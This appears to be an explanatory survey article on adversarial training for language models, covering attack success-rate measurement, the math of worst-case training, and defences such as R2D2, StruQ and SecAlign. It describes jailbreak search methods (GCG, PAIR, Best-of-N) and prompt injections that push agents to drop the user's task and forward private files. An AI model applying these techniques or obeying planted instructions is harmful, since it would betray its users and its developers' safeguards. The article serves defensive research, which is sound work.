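# Adversarial training and randomised smoothing for language models: methods, guarantees and limits

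## Attacks on language models and how their success is counted

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are two methods for making machine-learning models harder to fool. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs on which a model fails and train the model on them. In randomised smoothing, they run the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and return the most common answer. Under some conditions this yields a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result. Researchers developed both methods on image classifiers during the 2010s and later applied them to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Applying them to language models has been difficult, partly because it is hard to define an attack on a language model and even harder to count how often one works.

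### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. All further computation uses these numbers. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

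Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples chosen to shape its behaviour. Refusal training is fine-tuning in which the examples or rewards teach the model to decline harmful requests. It makes a forbidden answer less likely, but usually not impossible.

### From altered images to altered text

The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They always found one, typically too faint to see, and many of the altered pictures were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly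 readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much fainter changes, chosen on purpose, left none.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined a small change to an image as one that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. They also explained why such a small change can fool a model. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. Because an image has so many pixels, the total can move a lot even when ε is tiny.

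Anyone can check whether an attacker kept to a limit of this kind, and if ε is small enough the picture still shows the same object, so the right answer has not changed. Text has neither advantage. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that nobody knows how best to measure the distance between two sentences, and that an attacker cannot apply a gradient directly to words. A gradient gives the direction in which to nudge each input number to increase the model's error, but a word cannot be changed by a small fraction. Alzantot and Sharma (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that a reader can see every change to a text. As a workaround, they mention treating the embeddings as the input, since those are continuous.

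The number of altered words is a poor measure of how far a text has moved from the original. Changing "summer" to "winter" in a line of Shakespeare alters its meaning, while a good paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorted the limits that researchers had placed on text attacks into four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original in its characters, or look unaltered to a reader. Which of these limits matter depends on the attacker's purpose.

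An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how strictly it is required to preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier errs. Human judges rated whether the meaning had survived on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "agree", and gave the two attacks average scores of 3.28 and 2.70. When the researchers tightened one attack's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent vulnerability had come from sentences whose meaning had changed, but some genuine adversarial examples remained. In one, making a single noun plural caused the classifier to label a negative film review as positive.

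### Three different goals

Fooling a classifier is the goal closest to the image case. The attacker might be a spammer who can change a message's wording but must keep its sales pitch. The model fails when it gives the wrong label, which can be checked against a correct one.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get a chat model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The user controls the whole prompt and often a whole conversation. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the attack as a transformation T that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the model's reply fulfils P. The definition does not require T(P) to resemble P.

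Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard the lack of a limit on changes to the input as a basic difference from attacks on images. An image attack is interesting only if the image still shows the same object, so it makes sense to limit the change. A jailbreak's output is forbidden whatever the input was, and the attacker may use any string. "Harmful" also has no formal definition. Some researchers argue instead that a rule that holds in every context should be easier to enforce than correct labelling of every image. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard even to define what the model must never produce.

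*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which work against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which work against the intent of its user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or message read by an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker controls only that text, and the agent fails if it drops its user's task to follow the planted instructions, for example by forwarding private files. The weakness arises because developers join their own instructions and untrusted text into one prompt. Current models enforce no security boundary inside that prompt, according to David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Failure is easier to establish than with jailbreaks,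 because developers can check a log to see whether the agent sent the files.

### What attackers know and how they search

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and know, and what resources they may use. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Everyone has this access once a developer publishes the weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, because some services return token probabilities and others return only the finished text.

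Five families of attack recur in research on defences. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced one of them, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses white-box gradients to guide a search for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to comply when added to a request. The strings usually look like gibberish, and some also work on models to which the attacker has only black-box access. The search needs many queries. Nasr and colleagues put the number at 256,000 for a string of 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each).

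PAIR needs no gradients. A second language model rewrites the request, receives the target's reply and tries again, so its prompts are ordinary prose. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes Best-of-N, which makes random surface changes to a request and resubmits it until one version succeeds. People also write jailbreaks by hand, using fiction, role-play or persuasion. These are semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of the text. Multi-turn attacks approach the forbidden content gradually over a conversation.

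Automated search was better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but Rando and colleagues judged in 2025 that people were still better at attacking language models. The strongest tests of a defence use adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against that particular defence.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted cases in which an attack works. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of harmful requests with a testing procedure, takes one reply to each test prompt and defines the rate as the fraction of replies that a judge marks as successful. Many other studies allow several attempts at each request and count it as broken if any of them succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figure is then a share of the attacker's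 goals, not of attacks.

The difference is large. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try against a model succeeds independently with probability p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten tries, about 64% after fifty (1 − 0.98^50), and 87% after a hundred, with no change to the model.

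Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and GCG scored 31% on the same model, but the first attack was allowed 392 replies per request and GCG only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Asking for many replies to the same request can greatly raise the measured success rate, even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023, with no attack applied. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% by their strictest measure. With 100 replies per request, half of the requests had at least one success by the same measure, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%.

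The formula assumes a single p, but p differs from request to request, so applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many requests repeated tries will break. Suppose half of the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 2%, but fifty tries break about 44% of the requests, not the 64% that the formula gives. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is still 2%, but extra tries break no additional requests.

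Real data show this flattening. Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, with 159 requests from HarmBench. Unaltered requests succeeded 0.6% of the time on a single try. With random variations, the success rate rose to 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would have risen to almost 100% long before 10,000.

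Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the variation in per-request chances to forecast success rates. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have chances close to zero. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation was weaker than a rival attack on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth. The beta assumption does not always hold. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N combined with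 other techniques, some requests succeeded on nearly every try and a large share failed on all 100, a pattern that no single beta curve could fit.

### Who decides what counts

Every success rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The crudest judge is a list of stock refusal phrases, which counts any reply containing none of them as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a language model that scored whether each reply refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. For an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, the phrase list counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%), while the language model counted 4 (2.7%). Many of the replies were worthless. Of 50 from one target model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

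A judge can also be equally accurate on two models and still misrank them. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the judge's errors alone produce measured rates of 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one model, but catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the other. Seemingly minor settings can also affect the measured rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the reply could change it by up to 30% when the judge was a phrase list.

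Rando and colleagues note that a defence can also achieve a low attack success rate trivially, by refusing every request. Studies of defences therefore need to measure over-refusal as well, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process. No test of over-refusal is complete, because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks and any fixed set of harmless requests covers only some of them.

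## Adversarial training as a worst-case objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its average error on a set of examples. Adversarial training instead lowers the error on the most damaging version of each example that an attacker could produce within stated limits. Several of the first researchers to apply it to text classifiers wanted to improve ordinary accuracy rather than stop attackers.

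### The formula and the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ in S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

x is an input, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and S is the set of changes allowed, such as shifting every pixel by at most ε. E is the average over examples. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer part finds the weights that minimise the average of these worst-case losses. Formulas of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s.

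Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a neural network, so the training program alternates between two steps on small batches of examples. It first holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to each example that raises the loss. It then holds those changes fixed and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss on the changed examples. The next batch needs a new search because the changes that raised the loss most under the old weights may raise it little under the new ones.

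The second step may not lower the worst-case loss, because a different change may become the worst one once the weights move, and the update doesn't account for this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the step still goes in a useful direction if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

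### A worked example

Suppose a classifier multiplies its two inputs by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5), whose correct label is positive, gets a score of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. The logistic loss, a standard choice, is log(1 + e^(−score)) for a positive example, or about 0.20 here.

Suppose an attacker may change each number by up to 0.4. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the first number, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The input becomes (0.6, 0.9), the score falls to 0.3 and the loss rises to about 0.55, so the answer is still barely correct. In general, changing each number by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 3ε here. The answer therefore flips once ε exceeds 0.5. For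 example, a change of 0.6 gives a score of −0.3.

Adversarial training then updates the weights using the shifted point. For a positive example, one step of gradient descent adds the input to the weights, multiplied by the step size and by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. With a step size of 1, the shifted point changes the weights by 0.43 × (0.6, 0.9), while ordinary training on the original point would change them by 0.18 × (1, 0.5).

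| | Before training | After one ordinary step | After one adversarial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | (2, −1) | (2.18, −0.91) | (2.26, −0.62) |
| Score on the original input | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.95 |
| Worst score, changes up to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Worst score, changes up to 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.13 | 0.22 |

Both steps raise the score on the original input. The ordinary step also raises the sum of the weights' sizes from 3 to 3.09, which lets the attacker change the score slightly more. The adversarial step lowers the sum to 2.87. The attacker had pushed up the second input number, so training on the shifted point mostly shrinks the weight on that number. After this one adversarial step, a change of 0.6 no longer flips the answer.

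Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for this kind of classifier in general, training on worst-case inputs is the same as subtracting ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values from each example's margin before computing the loss. This resembles weight decay, which penalises large weights throughout training, but the adversarial penalty can fade once the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin.

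### From one gradient step to many

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial images, but their search was too slow to repeat throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and shifts each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

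x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

For a linear classifier like the one above, this is exactly the worst change. For a neural network it is an approximation, which works well if the network is almost linear within the permitted range. They gave the losses on clean and shifted images equal weight in training, and recomputed the shifts as the model changed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the error rate on such adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, since random changes to many pixels tend to cancel out.

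That test used the same one-step attack as the training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way with a large ε and tested them against a stronger attack, the networks had no resistance to it. A single step produces a narrow range of altered images, and the networks had learned to handle only that range.

Their own inner search was projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss. If a step leaves the range, the program moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. For MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε at 0.3, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

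A search of this kind could get stuck at a poor local maximum and miss a nearby change that raises the loss much more. To check, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better than PGD. This is good evidence for gradient searches on images, but it does not rule out rare points with much higher loss that such searches miss.

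The trained MNIST network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the figure was 45.8% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, although they could learn to classify unaltered images with ordinary training.

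### Perturbing embeddings to improve text classifiers

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied the one-step method to word embeddings in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, because words themselves cannot change by small amounts. They added a vector of fixed length ε to a text's embeddings, in the direction of rising loss. They also rescaled all embeddings to a standard size, because the model could otherwise have made the perturbation harmless by making its embeddings very large.

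They used this to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding usually matches no word and an attacker who submits text presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to label as positive or negative, the error rate fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. A variant, virtual adversarial training, penalises any change in the model's output under perturbation. It needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled reviews, and it reduced the error to 5.91%. Random perturbations reduced the error less than either method.

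The trained embeddings suggest why accuracy improved. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so a model trained to predict text gives them similar embeddings. Adversarial training moved "bad" from the third-nearest neighbour of "good" to the nineteenth, so a small movement in embedding space could no longer reverse the meaning of a review. On short snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, however, the virtual variant used alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%.

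*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the multi-step search to BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models then widely used for classification. The search takes more computation than ordinary training, because K steps need K forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. But a backward pass that computes the gradient for the embeddings can also yield the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB collects these weight gradients at every step of the search, averages them and updates the weights once at the end, so the model learns from the intermediate points as well as the last one.

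Zhu and colleagues also focused on ordinary performance rather than security. On GLUE, a group of nine language-understanding tasks, BERT's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. The gains were modest, but adversarial training on images usually lowers ordinary accuracy. They measured robustness only in embedding space, as the largest rise in loss that a search could find close to each example. On the GLUE task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00014 with FreeLB and 0.00061 with ordinary training. Standard PGD training did much worse than ordinary training, with a median rise of 0.0128.

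The FreeLB paper argued that an attacker who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because the first can reach points that correspond to no word. But FreeLB also limits the size of the perturbation, and a synonym's embedding can lie outside that limit. Robustness to these small perturbations therefore may not protect against word substitutions. FreeLB is still used as a baseline for defences, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three search steps.

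### Word substitutions, fixed and freshly searched

The other approach is to train on real altered text. The method that takes the least computation is to attack a finished model once, add the resulting examples to the training data with their correct labels, and train again. Alzantot and Sharma did this in 2018 with 1,000 film reviews in which their attack had replaced words with synonyms. The new model classified almost all of the added reviews correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

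A large network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples can memorise the right answer to each one without changing how it responds to the many other possible alterations. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word to change to one of a few similar words and found that the median IMDB review had 10^31 permitted versions. The fixed examples are also errors of the model before retraining, and the retrained model makes different errors. Searching for new examples against the current model during training avoids both problems. Once the model handles one altered review well, that version no longer has a high loss, and the search finds another.

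Generating new adversarial examples at every update is not enough if the search for them is too weak. Networks trained this way with the one-step image attack still overfitted to it because its examples were so similar.

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared the two approaches directly. They allowed synonyms for at most 10% of the words in a text, and filtered out substitutions that changed the part of speech or read unnaturally. Graduate students labelled 96% of the attacked reviews correctly, against 98% of the originals, so the changes seldom altered the right answer. A review counted as robustly classified only if neither of two attacks could find an error within 2,000 calls to the model. For fresh searches, half of every training batch consisted of new attacks on the current model. These are their results for BERT on IMDB:

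| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| Fixed adversarial examples | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Eight random substitutions per review, fixed | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| FreeLB | 93.9% | 62.5% | 1.8× |
| Fresh search at every step | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

Fresh searches were by far the most effective but also took by far the longest. Fixed adversarial examples helped here, unlike in 2018, but eight random alterations per review helped more and took much less time. With only one random alteration per review, accuracy under attack was 50.3%, so a single adversarial example helped more than a single random one. Training on fixed examples from TextFooler, an existing synonym attack, even lowered accuracy against randomly chosen substitutions, from 73.1% for the undefended model to 67.7%.

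FreeLB's 62.5% is a good result for less than double the training time, though well below what a search over real words achieved. An improved version, FreeLB++, may narrow the gap. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, found that FreeLB++ beat the other defences tested, including some published years after the original FreeLB.

The effect on ordinary accuracy varies more than the IMDB table suggests. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that when the researchers regenerated their adversarial examples on each pass through the data, the attack's success rate gradually fell, but so did accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) reports that adding as few as 250 adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy at judging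 whether one sentence follows from another, with the largest gains when other training data were scarce. Higher accuracy on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence that a model resists attack.

### Bounding the worst case from above

A search can only underestimate the worst-case loss, since it may miss the most damaging change. Jia and colleagues thought that running a new search at every training step would be too slow, so they trained on an overestimate instead. For each word, they found the lowest and highest values of each number in its embedding across all permitted substitutes. They then carried these ranges through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that must contain every possible loss. In the linear example above, with changes of up to 0.4, the first input number lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between 0.1 and 0.9, so the score must lie between 0.3 and 2.7. Training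 lowers a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and the upper end of the loss range.

Under a synonym attack on IMDB reviews, ordinary models classified about 8% correctly, models trained with four random alterations per review 35%, and the best model trained on the upper bound 75%. For 74.2% of reviews, the ranges also provided a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted combination of substitutions could change the correct answer. Training on the bound reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

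These networks were small. The ranges widen with every layer because the method ignores how values inside the network depend on one another. Ivgi and Berant considered the ranges too loose to be practical for transformers, the design behind modern language models.

### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

If an input's true worst-case loss over the set S is low enough, no change in S can make the model misclassify it, whatever method the attacker uses. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with ε at 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when the attack slightly exceeded that limit. A classifier trained on synonym swaps has no guarantee against added sentences, paraphrases or spelling errors. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, the model trained on fresh searches reached 81.9% accuracy against a genetic algorithm not used in its training, compared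 with 54.1% for the undefended model. This shows that the model had not merely adapted to one search method. But the genetic algorithm chose from the same permitted substitutions, so the result does not show how the model would perform against other kinds of change.

Training against a search doesn't prove that a model is robust, even within S, and an attacker who searches longer than the training program did may find inputs it missed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured this on classifiers built from language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. They trained some of the classifiers in rounds against GCG, the gradient-guided search for token strings. Attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing power, and at every model size studied it rose when both sides doubled their computing power.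 Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but more computing power. The attacker's advantage shrank with model size, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could gain the advantage with large enough models if the trend continues.

The formula also averages over data, and a program can search for worst cases only around the examples it has. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) apply the same objective to chat models, with S as the set of allowed changes to embeddings. They point out that a low worst-case loss around the training prompts does not guarantee a low loss on other natural prompts, such as the same request put in the past tense.

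## Fine-tuning on attack prompts

The most direct way to train a chat model against attacks is to fine-tune it on the texts that attackers send. Developers collect or search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave, pair it with the answer they want, train the model on the pair, and then attack the new model. The prompt may be anything from a request with a gibberish suffix to a harmful request rephrased in the past tense. The answer they want is a refusal for a jailbreak, and a response to the user's own task for a prompt injection. Developers also mix in ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on attacks and refusals could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

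A jailbreaker may write any prompt, so this training has to make certain outputs unlikely whatever the input. Mazeika and colleagues contrast it with adversarial training on images, which makes a model's output change less when an example is altered slightly.

### Human attackers and an injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) still used human attackers. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted methods for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They used fan fiction as a test case. A language model was given three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected any proposal it classified as injuring a character. A failure was a proposal that injured a character but was not rejected.

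Contractors labelled 166,210 story snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury, and the researchers trained a first classifier on them. Three rounds of attack followed, with retraining after each:

- Contractors wrote snippets by hand that described an injury but got a low injury score from the classifier. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model from 2020, paraphrased the hand-written attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
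- Contractors rewrote snippets with a software tool, which added 4,904 examples. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how far each one lowered the score.

People then labelled all these examples, because many did not clearly describe an injury. They marked 46% of the hand-written snippets, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites as injurious.

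Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. The average rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool and from 13 to 26 with it. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not removed.

The researchers found that adversarial training brought no improvement on ordinary stories. They collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and every version of the classifier missed two or three, including the version with no adversarial training. There was little room to improve because they had set the classifier to reject anything with an injury score above about 0.2%. At that threshold it also rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets, though readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

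Ziegler and colleagues concluded that training had increased robustness to attacks similar to those used in it but had not eliminated failures. The contractors' later attacks were mostly borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implied, but the researchers could still construct blatant examples with the tool. They had hoped for a filter that never let an injury through, and later judged that they had fallen well short. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the attacks by their style. They also thought they should have retrained it much more often, because contractors kept reusing tactics that worked.

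### R2D2: a pool of attacks that changes with the model

In the 2024 paper that introduced HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues also presented Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which fine-tunes a model against an automated attacker that refreshes its prompts at every update. They report that Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, with negative results, and that Ge and colleagues had generated new prompts four times during training.

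R2D2 uses GCG, the gradient-guided search for token strings. A full search for every training example would take far too long, so the program keeps a pool of 180 attack cases and improves them little by little. Each case consists of a prompt and a target, which is the text of a compliant reply that the attacker wants the model to produce. Training runs for 500 iterations, each of which goes as follows:

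1. The program draws eight cases at random from the pool.
2. It runs five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current model, continuing from where the last search on that prompt stopped.
3. It computes three losses and updates the model's weights to lower their sum.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets a random 20% of the pool, which keeps the prompts varied.

The "away" loss penalises the model for giving the attacker's target a high probability:

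away = −log(1 − p(target | prompt)).

If the model gives the target a probability of 90%, this loss is 2.30. At 10% it is only 0.11. By itself, the away loss would leave the model free to comply in other words, so a "toward" loss trains it to give a fixed refusal:

toward = −log p(refusal | prompt).

The third loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of normal conversations, and its purpose is to keep the model useful.

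Mazeika and colleagues applied this to Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, while the developer's own chat version of Mistral 7B scored 6.5. This is a moderate loss of quality, but MT-Bench does not measure over-refusal.

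The protection was much weaker against attacks unlike GCG. The closest comparison is with Zephyr 7B, which started from the same base model and had similar fine-tuning without R2D2. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench's test requests:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |
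| None (the plain request) | 67.8% | 15.0% |

TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to write and revise its prompts, and both attacks kept most of their original success rate. As the last row shows, Zephyr complied with about two thirds of harmful requests without any attack, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to refuse rather than from the search for worst cases. Averaged over all the attacks in the paper, the two Llama 2 models were still more robust than the R2D2 model. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

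### Teaching models to ignore planted instructions

Defences against prompt injection have an advantage over defences against jailbreaks because nobody has to decide what counts as harmful. The model should follow the user's instructions and ignore any instructions in the data, even harmless ones. A program can therefore build training examples from any set of ordinary tasks.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a flaw in early payphones. The phone network sent control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could get free calls by playing the right tone. Engineers fixed this by separating the two channels. StruQ is designed to do the same for language models, using a software front end and a specially trained model.

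The front end puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, marked by special tokens that appear nowhere else. It deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, repeating the deletion until none remain, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into another. This blocks a strong family of attacks in which the planted text imitates the end of the user's task and the start of a new one. But the model still receives both sections as one sequence of tokens, and it learns to treat them differently only through training.

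Chen and colleagues trained the model on a standard collection of tasks, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added an instruction from another randomly chosen task to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and fake section markers before the planted instruction. They left tasks without data unchanged. In every case, they trained the model to answer the trusted instruction.

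They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 208 tasks, mostly with a planted instruction to print a certain word. The strongest attack written by hand succeeded 96% of the time on each model without the defence. With StruQ, no such attack succeeded more than 2% of the time. That includes attempts to slip past the filter with markers that closely resembled the real ones. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Automated searches did better:

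| Attack | Llama | Llama with StruQ | Mistral | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the attack's wording was fitted to the task. Hand-written attacks used the same wording for every task, while the searches adapted it to each one. Like the hand-written attacks, the planted instructions in training were not fitted to the task, since they came from other tasks chosen at random. In 68% of the TAP attacks on the defended models, the planted text was closely related in meaning to the user's instruction.

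### Training on the wrong answer as well

StruQ trains the model only on the answer it should give. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is enough for a classifier but not for a language model. A classifier has few possible labels, so making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can produce V^L replies of L tokens, so making one reply more likely may barely affect the probability that the model obeys the attacker.

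One method trains the model on triples: an input x that contains a planted instruction, the wanted answer y_w and the unwanted answer y_l. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the data supplied with the request contains a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted answer is the function, and the unwanted answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers are already in the original collection of tasks, so nobody has to write or label anything.

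The training method is direct preference optimisation, which developers also use to teach models which of two replies people prefer. Its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the unwanted answer by 20 and leaves that of the wanted answer unchanged, the loss falls to 0.13. The comparison with the old model discourages the new model from drifting far from it.

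In an experiment on Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of unwanted answers to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300. Chen and colleagues then attacked two newer models with GCG and two other automated searches. On the two models, the strongest search succeeded 27% and 45% of the time against StruQ, but 1% and 8% of the time against SecAlign, whose training included no attacks of this kind.

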